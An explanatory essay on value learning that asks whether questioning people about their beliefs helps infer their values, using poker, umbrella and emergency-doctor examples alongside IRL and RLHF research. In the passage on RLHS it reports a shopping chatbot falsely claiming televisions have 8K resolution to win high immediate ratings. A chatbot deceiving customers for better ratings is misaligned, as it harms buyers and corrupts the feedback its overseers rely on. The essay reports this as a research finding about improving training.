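# Learning what people value by asking what they believe

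## Why ask about beliefs in order to learn about values?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from evidence about them, usually their behaviour, such as what they buy, which road they take to work, or how they bet. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices to forecast how people will respond to a new tax or price. Since about 2000, computer scientists have done something similar to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down by hand. Both groups face the difficulty that behaviour depends on what people believe as well as what they want, and an observer sees only the joint result. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry morning may expect rain, or he may expect none and simply like the umbrella. Asking him whether he expects rain might settle the matter sooner than watching him for another month, and this is the idea behind the proposal to learn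 people's values by asking about their beliefs.

Here, a person's beliefs are the probabilities they assign to possible states of the world, and their values are what they want. A commenter on *Oracle AI*, a short post about making a question-answering AI safer by separating the two, described beliefs as the contents of someone's map and values as the properties they want the territory to have.

The standard rule for joining the two is expected utility. A utility function u(a, s) gives a number to the result of taking action a when the world is in state s. The person weights each of these numbers by the probability p(s) they attach to that state, and adds them up:

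EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

They then pick the action with the highest total. When one action leads to the next, as in driving across a city, the utility function is replaced by a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number to each action in each state. The person maximises the expected sum of these rewards over time, usually counting later ones slightly less. Their beliefs must now cover the effects of actions, so they include p(s′|s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after doing a in s. A person's policy is the full rule for what they would do, including what they would say, in every situation.

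None of this requires a brain to store such a function. Another commenter under *Oracle AI* objected that brains plainly don't store one, but granted that people have fairly stable preferences between some states of the world. The formalism requires only that people choose as if they had done the sum, and it is often doubtful that real people do even that.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a high reward. This works for chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, but is less useful for cleaning a table, because nobody has a formula for a clean table. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of the situations people were in and what they did, and looks for a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the method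 and its older counterpart in econometrics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the basic version, an algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, computes how someone with that reward would behave, compares the result with the record, and adjusts the function. Most versions allow for some randomness, so that people choose better actions more often but not always. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

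An algorithm cannot compute how a driver with a given reward would behave unless it attributes some beliefs to her, for instance about how long the bridge takes at eight in the morning. Researchers usually assume that the probabilities she acts on are the actual ones, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but their count of the unknowns shows why researchers make it. In a small problem with ten states and three actions, a complete record of behaviour fixes twenty numbers, two free probabilities in each state. The explanation behind that behaviour contains, by their count, 321 unknowns: one discount factor, twenty rewards and 300 transition probabilities (of which only 270 are free, since probabilities must sum to one). The transition probabilities are the driver's beliefs. If the researcher can estimate them from what actually happened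 and assume that the driver believes the same figures, only 21 unknowns remain.

This assumption is an old one in machine learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) noted that many methods treated the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state, as known or easy enough to estimate, and warned that a wrong model of them could make the inferred reward wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) similarly said that earlier researchers put in the true dynamics of the world and fitted a reward to whatever behaviour remained to be explained. Both papers set out to relax the assumption, but it persists in some recent methods. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without writing down the probabilities, still implicitly assume rational expectations.

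Assuming that people's beliefs are correct leads to errors about the values of anyone who is mistaken. If a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is shut, an observer who assumes she knows it is open will infer that she dislikes bridges.

### Alice's last hand

In June 2018 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published an example, devised by Xavier O'Rourke, in which assuming that someone believes the truth does not help much, because it is unclear what a well-informed person ought to believe. Alice is playing Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Only Alice and Bob remain in the final round of betting. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two particular cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised, and Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can either call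 (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the pot).

Alice could reason that Bob is very unlikely to hold the two exact cards that would beat her, and conclude that she has the better hand. Or she could note that he has played very confidently throughout, and conclude that he probably holds those cards.

She also has two possible goals, which are to win money or to take Bob home. If she wants to take Bob home, she wants to lose as much as she can in this hand, because she thinks that winning at poker will put him in a receptive mood. Her utility is then her winnings with the sign reversed.

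For example, suppose the pot holds 300, including Bob's raise, and calling costs Alice 100. Let p be her probability that Bob has the straight flush. Folding gains her nothing from this point on. Calling gains her 300 with probability 1 − p and loses her 100 with probability p, so its expected value is 300 − 400p. If she puts p at 0.01, calling is worth 296 on average, and a money-seeking Alice calls. If she puts p at 0.9, calling is worth −60, and she folds. For an Alice who wants Bob's favour, the values are reversed. Calling is worth −296 at p = 0.01, so she folds, and +60 at p = 0.9, so she calls. The threshold is p = 0.75 in both cases, but the money-seeking Alice calls below it and the Alice who wants Bob's favour calls above it.

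| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob's favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice believes Bob does not have the straight flush** | Call | Fold |
| **Alice believes Bob has the straight flush** | Fold | Call |

Each cell of the table is a belief-value pair that could explain Alice's behaviour. A pair is compatible if it predicts what she actually does. If Alice calls, two of the four pairs are compatible. In one she wants money and expects to win, and in the other she wants Bob's favour and expects to lose. Her call rules out half the explanations, but it doesn't rule out either belief or either value. The identified set, meaning all the values that belong to at least one compatible pair, still contains both money and Bob's favour. If she folds, the other two pairs are compatible and the identified set is the same. Whatever Alice does, her behaviour narrows down the combination of belief and value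 without narrowing down either one alone.

Alice's values would be identifiable if the available data and assumptions determined them, up to differences that do not affect her choices. For example, counting her winnings in cents instead of dollars, or adding the same bonus to every outcome, changes the utility function but not her choices, so an observer does not need to find out which version is right.

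Whether Alice wants money or Bob's favour is another kind of difference, though it too is invisible when she calls. Suppose she glimpses Bob's cards and sees the straight flush. She now folds if she wants money, but still calls if she wants his favour. A friend who tried to help by telling her what Bob was holding would help her win in the first case and lose in the second.

In longer problems it is harder to say which differences are harmless. Rawat and Rust describe a whole family of reward functions that produce the same policy as the true one. For any function h of the state, and with β as the discount factor, the reward

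r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r(s, a) itself, so long as the transition probabilities p stay as they are. Once they change, the two rewards can recommend different actions. An observer who only wants to predict more of the same can ignore the ambiguity. Someone who wants to know what the person would choose in a new environment cannot.

### The commenter's question

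Armstrong considered the obvious remedies and doubted all of them. Alice's earlier play and her behaviour after the game might not show what she wants. If she mainly wants money, she might still go home with Bob as a consolation prize, and if she mainly wants Bob, she might have played hard for money earlier because she thought he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Allowing her more actions, such as a raise meant to scare Bob into folding, would separate the four pairs better. But a realistic account would then also need more beliefs, about how Bob would respond to a raise, and more motives, such as a dislike of risk or some mixture of wanting money and wanting Bob, so the problem may not get easier. Asking Alice what she wants is also unreliable, because she has good reason to mislead people about both romance and poker.

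A commenter under the post asked whether one could learn a person's values by asking about their beliefs, since behaviour rules out some combinations of the two. In the poker case, Alice calls and says she thinks Bob does not have the cards. That rules out the bottom row of the table, and in the top row only the Alice who wants money calls. We therefore learn that she wants money without asking how she feels about Bob.

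The inference works only if she acted on the belief she reports and chose the action with the highest expected utility given that belief. Armstrong's worry about candour also applies to questions about beliefs, because he doubted that she would say honestly how she reads a poker hand, as well as whom she fancies.

Economists have also worked in the other direction, using what people value to learn what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they inferred what the players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves, with some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take. The commenter's proposal suits cases where what a person expects is easier to establish than what they want.

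Armstrong does not seem to have answered the question directly. His closest reply is a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, which concedes that a wider view of her life would normally resolve the ambiguity. One could see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she confesses to her closest friends, or how she acts if she catches a peek of his cards. The last of these comes close to the commenter's idea. A peek settles what Alice believes about Bob's hand, so her next move shows what she wants. If she instead truthfully said what she believed, one could infer what she wants in the same way.

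Armstrong holds, however, that such evidence is decisive only because people already share many assumptions about how other people work. Without those assumptions, one can describe an agent who wants Bob but acts exactly like the money-seeker in every situation. This fits his earlier argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal the preferences of an agent that may be irrational. He summarised the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

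*Figuring out what Alice wants part II* looks inside Alice instead, by modelling her as a short program. The program mixes two estimates of her chance of winning, one from the cards and one from Bob's manner, and calls if the result is above 0.5. That threshold suits a bet at even money, but at the stakes above, a player who wants money should call whenever the chance of winning is better than one in four. Changing the weight on the two estimates changes what the program seems to believe, and reversing the inequality changes what it seems to want. The four extreme settings reproduce the table. Two programs can therefore make the same call but differ visibly in their code.

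Even then, nothing in the code establishes that the estimate from Bob's manner, a number that depends on how confident he looks, represents a belief about his cards, as its label suggests. Alice may think Bob is a skilled bluffer and read his confidence as a sign of a poor hand. In that case, a program that appears to fold to save money is folding to lose. Armstrong suggests checking whether the number becomes more accurate with evidence. If it moves in the right direction each time Bob turns over his cards, there is better reason to treat it as Alice's estimate of his hand.

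## What does an answer about beliefs rule out, and which question rules out most?

Suppose that Alice tells the truth when asked what she thinks Bob is holding, and that she acted on that belief. People often do neither, but if we assume both, we can work out the most that an answer about beliefs could reveal about values.

### Taking a slice

Imagine the poker table extended to a row for every belief Alice might hold and a column for every set of values she might have. Her action leaves only the compatible pairs, and if she then states her belief, an observer can cross out every row but one. Write C(a) for the set of pairs (p, u) that predict action a. If Alice does a and reports the belief b, the values she might still have are

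{u : (b, u) ∈ C(a)}

The identified set is the projection of the compatible pairs onto the values axis. Her answer about her beliefs replaces this projection with a slice, the values compatible with the belief she reports. In the poker table, Alice's call is compatible with the values in both columns, but each slice contains only one value.

Sometimes an answer about beliefs rules out no values beyond those the choice already ruled out. If Alice picks vanilla over chocolate with both in front of her, the same tastes could explain her choice whatever she believes about Bob's hand, so asking about his hand adds nothing. Asking her before she has done anything adds nothing either, because every value is still possible under every belief. An answer can also rule out every candidate value. This happens if Alice calls and then reports a belief under which none of the candidates would have led her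 to call. Either one of the two assumptions has then failed or the list of candidates is missing the right one.

Other evidence about values also works by elimination. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on an unknown reward function. If an expert's policy is optimal, no other policy can earn more under the true reward. If a person prefers one sequence of actions to another, the true reward must give the preferred sequence at least as high a total. The rewards that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set, which further feedback can only shrink or leave unchanged. The framework assumes the probabilities linking actions to results are known, so each constraint applies only to values. When the observer is also unsure of the person's beliefs, behaviour constrains pairs of values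 and beliefs. A stated belief directly constrains only beliefs, and it excludes some values only because behaviour has already limited which values can go with which beliefs.

### What a dollar to Bob is worth

The poker example gave Alice only two possible goals, money or Bob's favour, but most people in her position would want some of each. Let k be how much she values a dollar for Bob relative to a dollar for herself. At k = 0 she cares only about her own money, and at k = 2 she values a dollar for Bob twice as much as one for herself. The stakes are the same as before, with 300 in the pot and 100 to call. For convenience, p now stands for Alice's chance of winning instead of the chance that Bob had the straight flush.

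If Alice calls and wins, she gains 300, and Bob misses out on the 300 he would have collected had she folded. If she calls and loses, she is down 100 and Bob is up 100. Compared with folding, calling therefore changes their money on average by

Alice: 300p − 100(1 − p) = 400p − 100

Bob: −300p + 100(1 − p) = −(400p − 100)

Counting each of Bob's dollars at k, the value of calling to Alice is

(400p − 100) − k(400p − 100) = (400p − 100)(1 − k)

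She calls when this is positive, which requires both factors to have the same sign. That happens when p is above 1/4 and k is below 1, or when p is below 1/4 and k is above 1. Setting k to 0 and then to 2 gives the two columns of the poker table.

Her call alone doesn't show which side of 1 her k is on. If she adds that she thought her chance was better than one in four, k must be below 1. Once the observer knows which side of 1/4 her belief is on, learning her exact p doesn't narrow k any further. The first factor is 20 at p = 0.3 and 260 at p = 0.9, but multiplying (1 − k) by either number doesn't change its sign. At both values of p, an Alice who cares nothing for Bob would call, and so would one who values his dollar at 99 cents.

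This is because money in this hand moves between the two players dollar for dollar, so her choice can show only which of them she would rather have it. To learn more, the observer needs a choice at a different exchange rate. Suppose Alice can give up x dollars so that Bob gains 100. She accepts if 100k is greater than x. If she accepts at x = 40 and refuses at x = 60, her k lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The offer does not depend on the cards, so the observer does not have to ask what she believes about them.

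The exact value of p would matter if Alice sometimes chose the worse option by mistake. In the most common model of such mistakes, the logarithm of the odds that she calls is proportional to the advantage of calling, here (400p − 100)(1 − k). Someone who knew p and how erratic she was could estimate k from how often she called over many hands, though the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the model described her mistakes.

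How precisely an observer needs to know k depends on what they will use it for. Someone playing Alice's next hand for her needs to know only whether k is above or below 1. Someone deciding whether to spend 50 of her dollars on a gift worth 100 to Bob needs to know whether k is above 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli make this point by measuring how uninformative feedback is for a given purpose. They find the decision whose worst result, over all the rewards still in the feasible set, is least bad, and the measure is how bad that result is. If the purpose is to estimate k, and the hand has shown that k lies between 0 and 1, the safest guess is 0.5, which could be wrong by as much as 0.5. After the two offers to help Bob, the safest guess is still 0.5, but it can be wrong by at most 0.1.

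### Larger sets of candidates

Now suppose Alice might hold any of ten beliefs and any of ten sets of values, which makes a hundred possible pairs. Each pair leads to one of three actions, and the pairs are spread evenly over the actions. Whatever she does, about 33 pairs remain. If she then states her belief in full, about three sets of values remain.

Before she answers, nearly all ten values still appear among the 33 remaining pairs. Each value is paired with ten beliefs and remains possible if any of those pairs survives. If the pairs were assigned to actions at random, the chance that all ten pairs for a given value were eliminated would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent. Her behaviour has eliminated two thirds of the pairs but hardly any of the values, so we learn most about her values when she answers. Real choices can separate values less well than this random assignment does. At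 the poker stakes above, every k below 1 predicts the same action at any given p, so we can't tell those candidates apart however many hands Alice plays and explains.

Armstrong doubted that a more realistic game would make Alice easier to read, because realism adds candidate pairs as well as evidence. Counting the pairs supports him. The original hand has two beliefs, two values and two actions, and two belief-value pairs remain possible whichever action Alice takes. Suppose she can also raise, which makes three actions. She may or may not expect Bob to fold to a raise, which makes four possible beliefs, and she may simply dislike risk, which makes three possible values. If the resulting twelve pairs are spread evenly across the actions, four remain after any action, twice as many as before. But a full answer about her beliefs still leaves one value, as it did in the original hand. Once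 she has given that answer, the extra beliefs don't matter, but extra values still can, because no answer about beliefs removes them directly. With thirty possible values instead of three, ten would remain after the same answer.

A full answer also gets longer as the setting gets richer, though more slowly than the number of candidates grows. Ten yes-or-no matters can combine into 1,024 beliefs, but ten questions are enough to identify which one a person holds. Problems that unfold over time are harder. The ten-state example from Rawat and Rust has 270 free transition probabilities, and nobody would sit through a question about each. Even a full set of answers would not determine the rewards without further restrictions on the rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if such a restriction is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. If people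 can report their beliefs, Armstrong's reply therefore loses most of its force for beliefs but keeps much of it for values.

### Counting bits

Anyone who can ask only a few questions needs a way to compare them. The usual measure is information gain, which is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With N equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ N bits. In general, it is −Σ q log₂ q, where the q are the probabilities of the possibilities. The information gained from a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses this measure to decide which robot movements to show a person, who then picks a favourite.

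After Alice calls, two pairs remain. If they are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. Asking what she thinks of Bob's hand leaves one pair whichever way she answers, so the observer gains one bit. If the two pairs had shared a belief, the observer would have known her answer in advance and gained nothing. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) applies the same rule to any yes-or-no question. The gain is greatest when the answer would be yes for half the remaining candidates, and zero when it would be the same for all of them. With ten equally likely beliefs, the observer gains 0.47 bits by asking about one of them by name, and one bit by asking a question that splits them five and five.

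These figures measure information about beliefs or about pairs, not about values alone. If Alice wants money in both surviving pairs and only her belief differs, asking about the belief gains one bit but no information about what she wants. In the ten-by-ten example, a full belief answer gains 3.3 bits about the pair, of which at most 1.6 concern her values.

The best question for learning about Alice's belief can differ from the best one for learning about her values. Suppose that before the hand, an observer considers every p from 0 to 1 equally likely, and k as likely to be above 1 as below it. Alice then calls. Asking whether her p was above 1/2 divides the remaining beliefs evenly and gains one bit about p, the most any yes-or-no question can. Asking whether it was above 1/4 gains only 0.81 bits about p, but it also gains 0.81 bits about k, because the answer shows whether her k is above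 or below 1. The question about 1/2 gains just 0.31 bits about k, because if Alice says no, her belief could still be on either side of 1/4. The best belief question for learning about values divides beliefs at the point where the action changes.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a similar distinction for a machine that learns a task by requesting demonstrations from an expert. Requesting demonstrations in situations the machine already knows to avoid may help if the aim is to learn the expert's reward function for its own sake, but it wastes time if the machine only has to perform the task.

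Asking Alice directly whether she wants money or Bob's favour also gains one bit after her call. In the ten-by-ten example, a full and truthful answer about her values would gain all 3.3 bits the observer still lacks about them, about twice as much as a full answer about her beliefs. Asking about beliefs therefore makes sense only where people can report their beliefs more easily or more willingly than their values. For example, many people could say whether they expected to win the hand, but few could put a number on how much they value a dollar going to Bob.

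Bıyık and colleagues account for how hard a question is to answer. Information gain also equals the asker's uncertainty about what the person will say, minus the person's own uncertainty when choosing an answer. In their example, a robot knows that someone would like it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. An older method, which scores questions by how many hypotheses they are expected to remove, gives its highest score to a question whose options are identical, while information gain gives that question the lowest score. For the same reason, asking Alice whether her chance was above one in four is a good question if she thought it was 90 percent and a poor one if she thought it was about 26. The researchers also assign each question a cost, and prove that the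 robot should stop once every remaining question's cost exceeds its information gain.

The number of bits an answer provides doesn't depend on the stakes, but the value of asking does. Suppose a piece of software is about to play Alice's next hand for her, at the same stakes and with a 0.9 chance of winning, and assigns equal probability to k = 0 and k = 2. Calling is worth 260 to her if k = 0 and −260 if k = 2, so on average it is no better than folding. If the software first asks what she believed when she made her earlier call, her answer reveals which k she has, and the software calls only if she wants money. Asking is therefore worth 130 on average. At a hundredth of the stakes, the question would still gain one bit but would be worth only 1.30. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes that AI assistants choose their questions by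 how much an answer should improve what they do next, minus the burden on the user of being asked and replying.

Someone still has to come up with the questions. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) starts from a list of candidate questions in plain language, uses a trained model to simulate the answers a person might give to each, and picks the question with the largest expected gain. In principle, the list could include questions about what the person believes.

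Earlier evidence can also show which questions to ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has watched someone demonstrate a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. People can't attend to everything at once, so they may keep the cup well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. The robot keeps its estimates for the features that the demonstrations taught well, discards its estimates for those they taught badly, and sets its estimates for features that don't matter close to zero. It then asks the person to choose between two movements at a time. Most of its remaining uncertainty concerns the badly taught features, so questions about those have the highest information gain.

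In simulations, the reward after five questions was on average 13 percent higher than with a standard method, and at most 30.8 percent higher in any setting. The robot can also say which feature it is unsure about, and in a study with twelve people, this explanation and the better starting estimates each improved the result. But an explanation can focus attention too narrowly. In simulations with one badly taught feature, performance with explanations peaked early and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. One participant in the study was also unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

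Merker and colleagues ask about preferences and assume that the person judges the movements correctly. Their approach would extend to beliefs if the observer first worked out which possible beliefs, given the behaviour, would point to different values, and then asked about those. Collecting a different kind of behaviour can also narrow the candidates. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that a few demonstrations narrow the possible rewards more than a few comparisons do, but that unlimited comparisons narrow them more than unlimited demonstrations, because comparisons can rank every course of action against every other.

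### Decisions made in doubt

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people's uncertainty can make their values easier to infer. Its argument also shows when a precise answer about beliefs is worth having.

The main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss she assigns to treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss she assigns to failing to treat someone who is. If she puts the probability of a heart attack at q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating has the lower expected loss, or an equal one, when q is at least c, so she treats every patient whose probability reaches c and nobody below it. An observer who knows q for each patient can find c by looking for the probability at which her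 decision changes. If she treats at 0.2 and sends patients home at 0.1, c is between 0.1 and 0.2.

If every patient arrived with a conclusive test result, q would always be 0 or 1. A doctor with any c between 0 and 1 would then treat the sick and send the healthy home, so no number of decisions would reveal how she weighs the two mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method of inference can recover this from her decisions. In another of their examples, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, but people who care more about public health than about freedom of movement might quarantine one who has some symptoms and no test.

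They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of failing, an observer needs at most

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, rounded up, where p_c measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the figure is about 740.

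Unlike Alice's threshold, the doctor's depends on her values. At the poker stakes above, Alice's threshold is one in four for every k, and only the direction of her choice changes as k passes 1. Recording many hands at different values of p would therefore reveal nothing more about the size of k. For the doctor, each exact probability on either side of her threshold narrows the range for c. An observer learns most from precise beliefs when a person's threshold depends on their values and they sometimes face decisions close to it.

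Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows how medical records relate to actual heart attacks, and can therefore calculate the q that a rational doctor would hold without asking the doctor anything. If the doctor overestimates the risk, the observer gets her values wrong. Suppose c is 0.2, so that she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A patient's true risk is 0.1, but she thinks it is 0.3 and treats. The observer concludes that c is at most 0.1, and so that she considers a missed heart attack at least nine times as bad. The observer would have avoided this error by asking for her estimate.

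Asking a doctor how likely a heart attack is would also help when she is busy and looks only at, say, blood pressure and heart rate. Her stated probability would summarise whatever she had looked at. Laidlaw and Russell analyse this complication at length. If the observer knows which information she uses, the number of decisions needed is the same as before. If not, it can grow with the square of the precision required, so that halving the error may take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. They are wary of questioning people, because people may judge a described choice differently from one they experience. But their concern is about questions that ask people to compare preferences in the abstract, and a doctor is used to estimating the chance of a heart attack. Whether she then minimises expected loss is a separate matter, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people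 often don't.

### Informing instead of asking

An observer who doesn't know what Alice believes can also change her belief to a known one, for example by showing her Bob's cards. The observer then doesn't have to rely on her account of what she thought. This works even if she has not yet acted, when asking about her belief would reveal nothing about her values. It can also explain what she did earlier. If she now plays for money, and her values have not changed, she must have called before because she expected to win. But the observer has to know the truth about the cards, and Alice has to accept it. Showing her the cards may also make Bob lose the pot.

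Giving the doctor a conclusive test result would have the opposite effect. The observer would know exactly what she believes, but she would no longer have the doubt that made her decisions revealing. Partial evidence that leaves her close to her threshold would be better for learning about her values. Economists have used information in a similar way to work out what people believe. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes one such method, which it credits to Lu (2019). An analyst gives people information and relies on them to update their beliefs.

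A hypothetical question is a compromise between asking and informing. For example, we could ask Alice what she would do if she knew that Bob had the straight flush, without showing her anything. *Position* (2026) argues against training AI to share people's misconceptions. It says that asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false is better than ordinary feedback, but only a partial solution, since they may answer with the same preconceptions.

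Some researchers want to correct people's beliefs before recording their preferences, to keep the mistakes out of the data. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In the paper's example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely tells her that two of the models have it. If she rates the chatbot immediately, she rates it highly, because her rating depends on what she expects to receive. *RLHS* instead simulates the purchase and shows the evaluator its outcome before asking for a rating.

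Training a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the value that customers actually got below zero. Training it with simulated outcomes raised both. Language models played most of the customers and evaluators, although a study with human participants also favoured the new method. A language model also simulated the outcomes and may have got some wrong, but its errors did not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot had nothing to gain by distorting the outcomes. An interviewer could instead have asked the customer what she thought she was buying. That answer and her high rating together correctly show that she wants 8K resolution, while the rating alone suggests that she wants the television.

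Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, test whether information changes people's judgements. They asked people to choose between videos of fast and cautious driving, to help train a self-driving car. Some participants had first watched the car drive safely, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crash favoured caution more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no such video. The analysis also included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people how the system really behaves before asking what they prefer. They insist on a representative sample of that behaviour, because a researcher could select clips to push the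 answers in any direction. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further, using training procedures and redesigned interfaces that lead people to answer according to the rule that the learning algorithm assumes.

Giving people information does not guarantee that they will study it. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) propose a two-stage survey for market research on a product that people don't understand and would find tedious to learn about. In the first stage, people predict the average answer to the second, with a large bonus for accuracy. In the second, they say how much they would pay for the product, under rules that could lead to a real purchase. The bonus is meant to make people learn about the product until their remaining errors are unrelated to one another and cancel out in the average. The researchers don't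 use the predictions to infer anyone's values.

In theory, if participants settle into a favourable pattern of behaviour, a large enough survey recovers the average amount that informed people would pay. Even if the pattern is unfavourable, the estimate is no worse than one made by a researcher who knew participants' initial beliefs but could not run a survey. Both results assume an unlimited budget. Camara and colleagues prove that no survey design can offer the same guarantees for the number of people who would buy at a given price, or for the price that would maximise revenue.

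## Could choices alone ever separate beliefs from values?

Alice's hand was ambiguous partly because the observer saw so little of her. Some belief-value pairs are harder to tell apart because they lead to the same choice from any set of actions, as long as the person cannot influence which state of the world occurs. An observer could watch a perfectly rational person bet, shop and travel for years without learning which of these pairs she had.

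### Two reasons to carry an umbrella

Nora thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Compared with leaving her umbrella at home, carrying it gains her 4 units of utility if it rains and loses her 1 if it stays dry. Its expected advantage is

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

Ruth puts the chance of rain at only 0.2, but she hates getting wet and hardly notices the umbrella's weight. Carrying it gains her 10 in rain and loses her 0.625 when it is dry:

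0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.5

For both women, rain adds 2 to the total and dry weather takes away 0.5. Ruth's probability of rain is 0.4 times Nora's, but her utilities in rain are 2.5 times as large, so the product is the same. In dry weather her probability is 1.6 times Nora's and her utilities are Nora's divided by 1.6. If this holds for everything they care about, the two will also make the same choices about taxis, picnics and bets on the weather.

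Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the general rule, which he credits to the economist Edi Karni. Pick any positive number a(s) for each state, and replace the person's probabilities and utilities with

p′(s) = p(s)a(s) / Σₜ p(t)a(t)

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s)

where x is what the person receives. Every expected utility is then divided by the same constant, so the ranking of actions stays as it was. Ruth is Nora with a set to 0.4 for rain and 1.6 for dry weather.

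A forecast doesn't distinguish Nora from Ruth. Suppose both hear a forecast of sunshine that is nine times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. Nora's probability of rain falls to 0.1 and Ruth's to about 0.03, and both leave their umbrellas at home. The forecast changes the odds by the same factor for each woman, so they still make the same choices. To tell them apart, the observer would need a further assumption, for instance about how often each expects to hear such a forecast.

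The difference still matters to anyone who chooses on their behalf. Suppose an assistant knows that the true chance of rain is 0.1 and packs each woman's bag according to her values. Nora's umbrella is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, so the assistant leaves it at home. Ruth's is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.44, so the assistant packs it. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry about Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if its mistaken beliefs were corrected. The AI would replace the beliefs but respect the values, so it would need to tell the two apart.

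The statistician Herman Rubin named the problem in the title of his 1987 paper, *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior*, where "prior" means the person's probabilities. If a person's choices are consistent, they determine a combined weight for each state of the world, but splitting that weight into probability and utility requires a further assumption.

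### Ramsey's coin and Savage's bets

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to separate beliefs from values, which the textbook chapter *Preference* explains. The observer begins with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person, such as whether the number of stars is even. Ramsey called such propositions ethically neutral. Suppose she is indifferent between "a holiday if the number is even, nothing if it is odd" and the same gamble with the prizes swapped. She must then think even and odd equally likely, because otherwise she would prefer the gamble that gives her the holiday in the likelier case.

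We can now use the stars as a fair coin to measure her utilities. Getting nothing is worth 0 and the holiday is worth 1. If she is indifferent between a good dinner and a gamble on the stars for the holiday, the dinner is worth 0.5. If she is indifferent between a theatre ticket and a gamble on the stars for the dinner, the ticket is worth 0.25, and so on.

Finally, to find her probability for some other proposition X, the observer looks for three rewards such that she is indifferent between having a for certain and having "b if X, c if not X". Then

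p(X) = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c))

If she likes the theatre ticket exactly as much as a bet that gives her the holiday if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, her probability of rain is 0.25.

This last step assumes the holiday is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If she would enjoy it twice as much in the rain, the same indifference implies a probability of 0.125. Baccelli argues that Ramsey's method therefore still has the problem. Either rewards can occur in more than one state, and their value may change between states, or the question can't be expressed in the framework.

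Choices don't reveal neutrality either. Neutrality here means being indifferent between a holiday in a universe with an even number of stars and the same holiday in a universe with an odd number, and nobody can offer that choice. Offering a gamble can also change what a person believes. In an example from *Preference*, someone must choose between peace in Syria and a gamble that brings peace if the number of stars is even and the ability to play the piano if it is odd. Anyone who took this offer seriously would have to revise their beliefs about Syria or pianos.

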